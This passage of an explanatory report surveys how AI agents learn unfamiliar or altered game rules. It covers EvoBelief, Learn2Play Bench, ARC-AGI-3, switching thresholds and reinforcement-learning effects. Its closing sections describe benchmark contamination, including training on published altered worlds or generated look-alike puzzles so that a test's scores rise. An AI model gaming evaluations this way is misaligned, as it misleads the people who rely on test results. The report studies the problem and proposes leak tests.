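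Exact matching is a strict standard even for rules that models know. On the unaltered famous laws, GPT-6 Astra predicted accurately in every attempt but matched the exact formula in 63% of them. The 1.7% exact-match rate on the altered laws therefore understates how much the model had learned about them.

### A locked door with unfamiliar rules

An agent in a physics simulation can run an experiment whenever it likes, but in a game it also has to move around and reach a goal in a limited number of turns. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in a room with three keys and a locked door, and has 24 steps to get through the door and lift a box in the next room. The red key matches the colour of the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, after which only the green key works, and the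 change is not announced.

They made three families of tasks:

- In the control family, the agent only has to find the right key, open the door and lift the box.
- In another family, the box can be lifted only when the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. After going through, the agent has to close the door and drop the key.
- In the remaining family, the right key unlocks the door but doesn't open it. The agent has to put the key down and try the door again with empty hands.

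The main comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. One agent relied only on what the model already knew and couldn't carry lessons from one episode to the next. It solved 49% of the control tasks, none of the tasks with the shut door and about 1% of those with the two-stage door. Misleading colours and silent key changes can't explain the difference, because all three task families have them.

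For example, the log of another agent without lasting memory shows it picking up the red key and trying the door three times, then trying the other keys until the blue one worked on the agent's fourteenth step. In the second room, it failed to lift the box three times in a row because the door behind it was still open, and it never closed the door.

The control is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of old beliefs, because the two harder families also need more steps and require the agent to discover an extra condition within a tight limit. An agent with no expectations about doors might fail them too. A fairer control would add the same number of steps but use ones the agent would expect, such as unlocking a second door in the usual way.

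The tasks were solvable. An agent that used the same model but could test its ideas and keep confirmed rules between episodes solved 78% of the tasks with the shut door and 80% of those with the two-stage door. It also improved on the control family, solving 81%. Wang and colleagues had used these layouts of the two harder families while developing their method, but on new layouts the agent still solved 70% of tasks across both families, compared with 1% for the agent without learned rules.

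They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without deliberate experiments, success fell to 0.4%, since the agent acts only on rules it has confirmed and it never confirmed the important ones. A version that ran experiments and learned rules but couldn't carry out plans based on them still solved 57% of tasks, against 70% for the full method on the same layouts. Discovering the new rules was thus the main obstacle in these games. Planning with them mattered less, partly because an experiment sometimes completed most of the task.

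### False beliefs that come from the game itself

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of 474 small games in which a model asks questions to find something hidden, such as a number or a path through a network. In one variant, called "counterfactual revision", the program gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The game's rules stay the same throughout, so despite the variant's name, the benchmark does not test altered rules.

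Because the false belief comes from the game itself, this variant tests whether models can give up a belief when told it is wrong, rather than whether they carry standard rules from training into an altered game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74% to 58%, and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 37%. The false answer did more harm than adding irrelevant text to the game, which lowered Gemini's rate by only 4 points and GPT-5.4's by about 6.

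Part of the fall may occur simply because some models never see the correction. The program seems to deliver it with its reply to the next question, so a model that submits its final answer straight after the false reply would miss it. If the rest of the fall comes from poor updating, models have trouble dropping even a belief they acquired a moment earlier. An agent that keeps looking for trees in a world where wood comes from grass may therefore have a general difficulty revising beliefs, as well as being influenced by what it learned about Crafter.

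## When should an agent stop trusting a familiar rule?

Some large models kept using a familiar rule after it failed in the altered games. This isn't always a mistake, because the failure may have been bad luck. To judge whether an agent gave up a rule too early or too late, testers need to know how likely it was, at each point, that the rule had changed.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which it is possible to calculate when an agent should stop trusting a familiar rule. The agent stands in a room where obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. But some chests have a changed lock, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces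 the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the message whether the key jammed or the lock was changed.

### Bad luck or a changed lock?

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 chests, or 5%, have changed locks. On the first try, the key fails on all 50 changed locks and on a fifth of the 950 normal ones, which is 190. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is therefore 50 out of 240, or 21%. A second failure leaves 50 changed locks and 38 normal ones, so the probability rises to 57%. After a third failure, it is 87%.

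In general, if v is the share of locks that have changed, the probability of a changed lock after k failures is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

The 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on a normal lock. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five.

| Failures so far | If 5% of locks have changed | If 30% have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 68% |
| 2 | 57% | 91% |
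| 3 | 87% | 98% |

Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The key will open the chest with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice when π is greater than 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The threshold is below one half because the key sometimes fails even on a normal lock. If 5% of locks have changed, the agent should try the key twice before switching, and if 30% have changed, it should switch after one failure. An agent with attempts to spare can try both tools, so the order affects only how soon the chest opens. The same threshold gives the quicker order.

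People face the same problem when rewards are unreliable. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which 37 participants chose between an option that paid off 75% of the time and one that paid off 25% of the time. The odds sometimes swapped without warning. Among simple rules that switch options after a fixed number of losses in a row, switching after two losses earned the most.

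How long an agent should keep trying a familiar action depends on how often that action fails by chance. In Crafter, hitting a tree always yields wood, so a single failure should be nearly conclusive evidence that the rule has changed, unless the agent has misread the screen or is facing the wrong way. But searching grass yields a sapling only 10% of the time. An agent that initially saw a 5% chance that the rule had changed would need 28 failures in a row before a change became more likely than not.

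### How reinforcement learning changed the decision

Nobody knows how strongly training has led a commercial model to predict that a key will open a chest. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore trained small language models from scratch on written records of 9 million games, to control everything the models learned. A program played those games, always trying the key first and switching to the hammer with probability π(k) after k failures.

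This way of playing reflects the right beliefs but doesn't win as often as it could. After two failures, with 5% of locks changed and one attempt left, always choosing the hammer opens the chest 57% of the time, while choosing it in only 57% of cases opens the chest 47% of the time.

The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within four to seven moves and 0 otherwise. Because of this limit, a model's decision after a few failures was its last chance to win. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key.

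| Situation | Probability of a changed lock | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% changed, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% changed, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% changed, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before reinforcement learning, the models had copied the program almost exactly. Those that had seen a rule many times were within two percentage points of the correct probability on average. Reinforcement learning then moved the models towards the better choice in both directions, although it could have made them more rigid because the key earns most of the rewards. On new problems, it closed between 74% and 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible play.

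### When the agent almost never tries the hammer

The result was different when the training games rarely showed a timely switch. A second program played most of these games and kept using the key until it had failed four times, which would be too late to win under the move limits. The researchers varied how many games this program played, which changed how often the models saw a switch after two failures.

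When the models had seen the hammer in one of every 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch from the key to the hammer. None of the 90 runs learned to switch when the models had seen it in one of every 232 decisions or fewer. In those runs, reinforcement learning even reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

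The models faced nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. When that tool failed, they could switch to an alternative. They learned to switch on all nine rules in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138 and on only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

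Rare switches are so hard to learn because of how the model is trained. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If three of four attempts at a chest with a changed lock use the key and fail, while one uses the hammer and wins, the average reward is 0.25 and training makes using the hammer more likely. If all four fail, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

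*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model has to press coloured buttons in the right order. With one passcode, the model was right 60% of the time at first and reached 100% within eight updates. With another, none of the 256 attempts in a group succeeded, and the model's success rate stayed at zero.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of successful groups in a run predicted whether the agent would learn to switch. A group of attempts at a problem is successful if the agent switches in time and wins in at least one of them. If q is the chance of this in a single attempt, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number, which the researchers could calculate before reinforcement learning began. The agent had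 an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35, about a one in ten chance when it was 10, and about a nine in ten chance when it was 80.

The number of successful groups explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 gives 25,600 groups, while groups of 256 give 400. With 5% of locks changed, the hammer works in only about 20 of 400 problems, so a run with 400 groups should have at most about 20 successful ones, however many attempts each contains. The agent learned to switch in nine of ten runs with groups of 4, but in one of ten with groups of 256. Repeating each of the 400 problems eight times raised the latter to all ten.

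More training also made the rarer switch learnable. At one in 232, no run had succeeded at first, but 15 of 20 succeeded with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly as the count predicted. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. Lower learning rates, for example, doubled or tripled it. But across 910 runs with different settings and model sizes, the number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of winning attempts or problems solved.

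Another controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on arithmetic problems set in different everyday contexts. Reinforcement learning extended the models' skill to a context that made up 1% of the earlier training data, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less.

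### What this means for a test

The number of failures a test allows can decide the score by itself. Suppose every lock in the test has changed, but the agent reasonably believes that only 5% have. If it gets two attempts per chest, it will use the key twice and score zero. With three, it will switch after the second failure and open every chest. If the tester instead tells the agent that 30% of locks have changed, two attempts per chest are enough for it to open them all, although its reasoning is equally good in all three cases.

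Real benchmarks also limit the number of attempts. In *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents receive a working design for a machine or structure, then have 20 attempts to repair it after properties such as friction or material strength change. GPT-5.5 solved 67% of one set of problems in at least one of two runs. Zhan and colleagues did not test longer runs, so we don't know how many of the remaining problems the model could have solved with more attempts.

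Agents that know how many actions they are allowed may respond to that limit rather than to a tool's failures. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything useful. Small models that were told they had eight actions mostly answered on the eighth. Doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth.

Telling an agent what has changed can also greatly raise its score. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven large models computer tasks in which one ordinary assumption no longer held, such as that files can be saved in a particular folder. Average success fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks. Adding a description of the exact change to the instructions recovered about 72% of the loss. In PACE-Bench, by contrast, revealing the exact changes did not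 raise the best result among the small models tested, probably because redesigning the machine was harder than identifying the changes.

Telling an agent when to switch goes further, because the agent no longer has to decide for itself. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), several groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice. Ye told agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for consistently using the working group rose from 0.14 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two weaker models barely improved. GPT-5.5 scored low at first mostly because it called other groups as well as the working one, so it usually completed the task anyway. Switching after one failure was the right advice there because a working tool never failed by chance,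 but it would often be too hasty with the key and the chest.

Testers could also mix standard and altered instances in known proportions. If every lock has changed, an agent that always tries the hammer first gets a perfect score. Including normal locks would penalise that habit, and testers could compare the agent's choices with the known probability that a lock has changed.

### Do large models weigh failures in the same way?

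Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' largest model had 85 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and used a language of 108 words. They also tried OLMo-3-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. After one failure, it switched to the alternative 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% of the time for rules it held strongly. This fits the idea that stronger expectations take more evidence to overturn, although the model was also less likely to choose the alternative to a strong rule before anything had failed. OLMo-3-7B could not play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to test reinforcement learning on it.

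Other experiments suggest that larger models don't always switch more as failures accumulate. In Zhang and colleagues' search test, models recognised 97% to 100% of a broken tool's results as useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents kept searching on almost all questions, and stopped to answer on at most 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on one question of 284, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception.

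More failures can even make an agent less likely to switch strategy. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models either a record of ten unsuccessful search steps or a neutral record of the same length. Compared with the neutral record, the unsuccessful one made Qwen3-Next 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch and Claude Opus 5 15 points less likely. For most of the other models, the difference was less than ten points. An agent following the formula would have become more likely to switch.

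An agent may repeat a failed action for reasons that have little to do with trusting a rule. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of a small model's failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same attempt at a task. So testers can't infer how strongly an agent believes a rule just from how long it keeps using it. If they know how often rules change and how often the right action fails, they can still use the formula to work out what the agent should have done.

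Some evidence suggests that larger models also need to practise with changed rules. After Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary computer tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on ordinary tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When altered tasks made up half of the training, it reached 28% on new altered tasks and did about as well as before on ordinary ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also reports long periods without progress followed by sudden improvement in models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, much like the all-or-nothing runs in the key-and-chest game. Neither experiment measured the number of successful groups, so whether that number predicts learning in models of this size remains untested.

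## Can current agents learn unfamiliar rules by playing?

The best agents of late 2026 can work out the hidden rules of a small, newly invented game by playing it. Weaker models often can't, and even strong ones sometimes stop investigating too soon. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks in which agents aren't given the rules. Learn2Play Bench (October 2026) lets an agent play each text game several times and measures how much it improves. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) counts the moves an agent needs to solve a visual game it has never seen.

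### A king with hidden tastes

In Poisoner, one of the twenty games in Learn2Play Bench, the player serves dishes to a king at a series of banquets. The game lists the available dishes and reports whether the king accepts the one chosen. His tastes depend on features such as saltiness and temperature, but the player has to discover which ones matter. The menu changes between episodes while his tastes stay the same, so remembering that the first dish on the list worked last time doesn't help.

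Li and colleagues describe two different ways of playing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, compared the dishes the king had accepted in the first two episodes and concluded that sourness didn't matter. In the third episode he accepted a dish that wasn't hot, so the model ruled out temperature too and tested saltiness next. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others.

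Some of the other games have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. Outcomes never depend on chance, so an agent can rule out bad luck when an action fails.

### Peak scores and improvement

Agents played most games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten. They did this three times per game, starting each run with no memory of the others. Li and colleagues expressed scores as a percentage of a reference score, which is the proven maximum for 14 of the 20 games. They report four measures:

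- the peak, which is the best score in each run, averaged over the three runs;
- the average score over all episodes;
- the learning gain, which is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few (two at each end of a five-episode run, three for ten);
- the learning slope, which is the number of points gained per episode along a straight line fitted to the scores.

The five hardest games make up half of each overall figure. All eleven models used the same harness, which let them keep notes and run programs.

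| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | 3.71 |
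| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | 2.72 |

Every model improved with practice. Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen had the largest gain, but the top few models' gains are too close to rank, given how much gains varied between runs.

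Li and colleagues conclude that the best human players still outperform the agents. Their human score of 84.3 combines the results of the top player in each game, chosen afterwards from 21 to 30 students by highest peak score, while each model's score is an average of three runs. The average participant peaked at 43.6, lower than every model except GPT-5 Mini. However, the agents could write programs to analyse their results, while the students played without code or AI tools.

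### Full records and summaries

To improve between episodes, an agent has to keep something from the earlier ones. Li and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, along with an agent that kept nothing, using Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. The simplest method put the complete record of earlier episodes into the model's instructions. The other four processed the record first. Reflexion and ReasoningBank wrote down lessons, Agent Workflow Memory saved sequences of steps from successful episodes, and EvoTest rewrote the agent's instructions and a small program that tracked the state of the game. The table shows averages over the three models.

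| What the agent kept | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 57.6 | 44.5 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 60.0 | 41.2 | +10.0 |
| EvoTest | 58.7 | 43.7 | +6.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 57.3 | 39.3 | +6.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 51.3 | 34.6 | +0.8 |
| Nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 |

The agent that kept nothing between episodes still reached a peak of 52.3. It could learn within an episode, use what the model already knew, and get lucky in one of several attempts. A high peak is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from earlier episodes. The gain is better evidence, because it averaged close to zero for this agent.

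The full record produced the highest average score and gain, though not the highest peak. With Kimi K3, it came first or joint first on every measure, but with Opus 5, EvoTest's peak was five points higher. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the results show that summaries often fail to improve on the full record, but not that the full record is always best. The full-record agent also had to process much more text, about 1.26 million input tokens per episode with Kimi K3, compared with 0.38 million for Reflexion.

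A summary can turn a single failure into a general rule. In GemForge, players fuse ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. An agent using EvoTest fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions later included a rule never to fuse gems of the second or third tier, which excluded many combinations it hadn't tried, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could at least have checked that the rule was based on one attempt.

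### The same rule in a new setting

An agent can also improve by repeating actions that scored well, without understanding why they worked. To detect this, Li and colleagues also ran the ten games that normally change between episodes with the same instance every time. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per episode when the instance stayed the same and 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 gained 4.1 and 3.5, respectively, while Qwen improved slightly faster when the instance changed.

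A version of Opus 5 that kept nothing between episodes had almost the same slope in both conditions (−0.5 and −0.4), which suggests that the changing instances did not simply become harder. Much of Sonnet's improvement therefore seems to have been tied to one instance, while most of Opus's carried over to new instances.

In a game called SynergyCorp, the player tries to please a series of bosses, and the objects on each boss's desk reveal which actions that boss prefers. By the tenth episode of one run, Opus 5 had learned to read these clues. It often picked an effective action immediately and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5, playing the same instance, used many of its 30 actions testing each new boss's preferences from scratch instead of inferring them from the desk, and scored 67.

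### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Its instructions say only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. Each game combines several mechanics and has several levels, starting with an easy one. Later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

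The designers built every game by hand and checked that it differed from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both in at most half the length of two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public then tried each game without preparation, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level.

An agent's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people playing for the first time. If h is the number of moves made by the middle-ranked person among those who finished a level, and a is the number the agent made, then

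level score = (h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. Suppose the human figure is 10 moves. An agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. In official tests, the run ends if the agent needs more than that. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that completes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, therefore scores about 6.7%.

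When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested, at 0.5%. In May, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) notes that the model interpreted the screen as objects and systems instead of pictures, and that it succeeded on early levels. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. That is only slightly more than an agent would get for completing the first level of every five-level game at human speed.

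In September the score jumped to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures all come from games the organisers keep off the public web, and from a standard harness that lets a model carry forward its notes. With a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%.

ARC Prize reports that Astra made fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The run that scored 62.7% was expensive, costing about $26,000 for 55 games.

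The organisers released their latest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could preserve its reasoning.

An accompanying competition required teams to run their agents offline on limited hardware. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, whose agents learn by playing without any retraining of the model. They test an idea about the rules with a short burst of moves, then record in a file whether they have confirmed it or ruled it out. These agents scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The first prize for research papers went to a method that gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that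 history with code. This fits the Learn2Play finding that the original record is worth keeping, and the model doesn't have to reread everything before each move.

### When the rules change after the agent has learned them

An agent that has learned a game's rules may still have trouble noticing when one of them changes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Agents first explore a world with no goal or score, restarting it as often as they like. They then do one of three tasks: predict a hidden part of the picture, reach a target arrangement, or detect a change in the rules.

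In the change-detection task, one rule changes partway through the test and the agent has to say when. Suppose clicking a square turns it blue for the first eleven steps and red from the twelfth onwards. Answering "twelve" earns full marks, a later answer earns partial credit, and an earlier one earns nothing. To succeed, the agent must have learned the original rule well enough to notice the change.

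Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models are much older than those that now do well on ARC-AGI-3, so the size of the gap is out of date.

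The models explored differently from people. People restarted every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. This is a good way to experiment, because a player who changes one action from the same starting point can see what that action does. The models repeated much less after a restart. Warrier and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains the scores, but they didn't test whether making models restart more often would help.

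They also found models sticking to rules they had learned while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. This happened especially when models had to predict the hidden part of a picture. The rules don't change in that task, so a contradiction means the model had learned the wrong rule.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports something similar in a grid game where an agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the area around it. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. Using one produces a key half the time if the agent has plenty of energy, but turns the tile into another hazard if the agent's energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile. Every 25 steps, conditions can shift and make actions less reliable or more costly.

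Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on both the smallest grid (50%) and the largest (38%). Some agents settled too early on a guess about how the hidden mechanics worked and didn't adjust after a shift. Most models scanned and measured their surroundings in the first few steps and then mainly moved around, although later shifts could make that early information unreliable.

Those rates are a poor measure of rule learning because the game also included misread tiles, failed moves and spreading hazards. An agent with the right idea about the special tiles would still see it fail half the time, so some of the apparent stubbornness may be reasonable, as with the key that sometimes jams.

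### Stopping too soon and failing to plan

The two clearest failures in the Learn2Play logs both involve Opus 5, one of the stronger models. In one run of GemForge, a fusion failed and the agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791. Unlike the EvoTest agent, it still had access to its earlier play, so keeping a record of play doesn't guarantee that an agent will question the conclusions it drew from that record.

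Stopping exploration is tempting because a plan that partly works gives a reliable score, while an experiment may waste the episode. Li and colleagues argue that people explore more than agents do. In games with a fixed instance, the three best human players changed more of their actions from one episode to the next than agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best on the next attempt in a third of cases, compared with 22% for the agents. However, the human figure comes from only 39 drops, and Li and colleagues had selected those players for their high peak scores, which makes new bests more likely. People also lose interest in exploring. In a game where players predict the outputs of an unknown machine, the two highest scorers ran dozens of tests in the first two episodes and almost none in the last two.

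In Haunted Inn, where the player assigns guests to rooms while avoiding hidden taboos, Opus 5 knew the rules but at first failed to plan around them. It had worked out and stated that actors and scholars must not be neighbours and that guests carrying lanterns must not get rooms with mirrors. It still placed each guest in any room that was safe at the time, and when the last actor arrived, no safe room was left. In the next episode it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Its score rose only from 100 to 115, and the guest list had also changed, so the new plan is better evidence of learning than the higher score.

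### What success shows

When GPT-6 Astra solves an unpublished ARC-AGI-3 game, or Opus 5 picks acceptable dishes from a new menu, the agent can't be replaying a solution that someone wrote down for that task. The improvement from episode to episode in Learn2Play also has to come from playing, since the agent that kept nothing between episodes did not improve on average.

These agents still use a great deal of general knowledge, such as that games have goals, that moving objects may be dangerous, and that experiments are easier to learn from when only one thing changes at a time. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately allows some of this as core knowledge. The Learn2Play games are written in ordinary English, which gives agents more clues. For example, an agent that reads a menu will probably guess that flavour matters before the king has tasted anything.

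Using this knowledge is a legitimate part of adapting to new games, but success in them doesn't show that the agent could learn rules when its usual guesses are useless. Counterintuitive rules come closer to testing that, because general knowledge suggests the wrong action. In the office game, an agent that relies on what it knows about work will start by working hard. Its first scores show how much that expectation lowers its performance, and its later scores show how quickly it learns to steal lunches instead.

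## Can altered environments be memorised in their turn?

Once testers publish an altered game, models can learn it in training. A model trained on a blog post about the office game in Learn2Play Bench could use the strategy of stealing lunches instead of working hard from its first move. Anyone can also look up the rules of the seven altered worlds in *Mars*. A guide to one of them might correctly advise players to mine stone with their bare hands to get diamonds.

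Designers can respond by making another world with the generator, the program that produces altered rules or new instances. This makes a guide to the old world useless, but an agent can also learn the regularities that all the generator's worlds share. For example, an agent that had practised in a thousand *Mars* worlds might know that the first piece of wood never requires a pickaxe, even in a newly generated world.

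Whether learning an environment's regularities counts as skill or contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. Some regularities hold in many games, such as better tools giving access to more materials, and an agent that learns them has become better at survival games. Others exist only because of how the designers wrote the program, such as the balance requirement that makes water more likely to be dangerous when lava is safe. If the test is meant to measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar rules, knowing about this requirement is contamination. Testers can tell the two apart by moving the agent to worlds from a different generator and seeing how much of its advantage remains.

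*ARC-AGI-3* is stricter. It says official scores should discount both preparation for particular public games, which it calls task-specific overfitting, and preparation for games of that general kind, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. Training on many artificial look-alikes would be domain-specific overfitting.

### How many levels does an agent need?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) measured this kind of memorisation. They introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level in every episode. After 256 million training steps, each agent played levels it had never seen. The drop from its score on the training levels shows how far an agent had come to depend on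 those levels.

The difference was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The ninth agent, which had seen about two million levels, did best on new ones. A deeper neural network also did better on new levels at every size of training set.

The following year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with Procgen, a collection of 16 games (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Agents had to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

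In another Procgen experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent had to start again from the first whenever it failed. Most agents learned to get through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

These agents were small networks that learned from images without any earlier training, so the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to language models. A language model already knows what coins and pits are and might need far fewer levels, but it can also memorise much more.

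CoinRun and Procgen vary only the levels, so they can't show how many sets of rules an agent would need to train on before it stopped memorising them.

### When the rules vary too

Even when the rules vary, a model may still learn the generator that produces them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to infer it from a few examples. The organisers keep the official test puzzles private, but they believe that developers, deliberately or not, trained leading models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer very new.

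*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for private puzzles that nobody has leaked. A model writes new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so a private puzzle will probably resemble one that the model has practised.

The organisers' evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. The model had almost certainly seen material about these puzzles in training, but this doesn't show that Google generated look-alikes or that the familiarity raised the score.

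A team from NVIDIA openly used artificial puzzles to win the 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. The model also kept training during the test, so we can't tell from the score how much the puzzles helped.

Qwen3-8B did better on new computer tasks with broken assumptions after practising on others. It may have become better at noticing that an assumption had failed, or it may have learned which assumptions the designers tended to break. Testing it on altered tasks from another team could help to separate these explanations.

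### Testing for a leak with fresh seeds

To find out whether a model has memorised published instances, testers can compare its scores on those instances with its scores on new ones from the same generator:

1. Draw two sets of seeds at random.
2. Publish one set, along with the settings and exact version of the code, and keep the other secret.
3. When a new model comes out, run it on both sets with the same harness.
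4. Compare the average scores.

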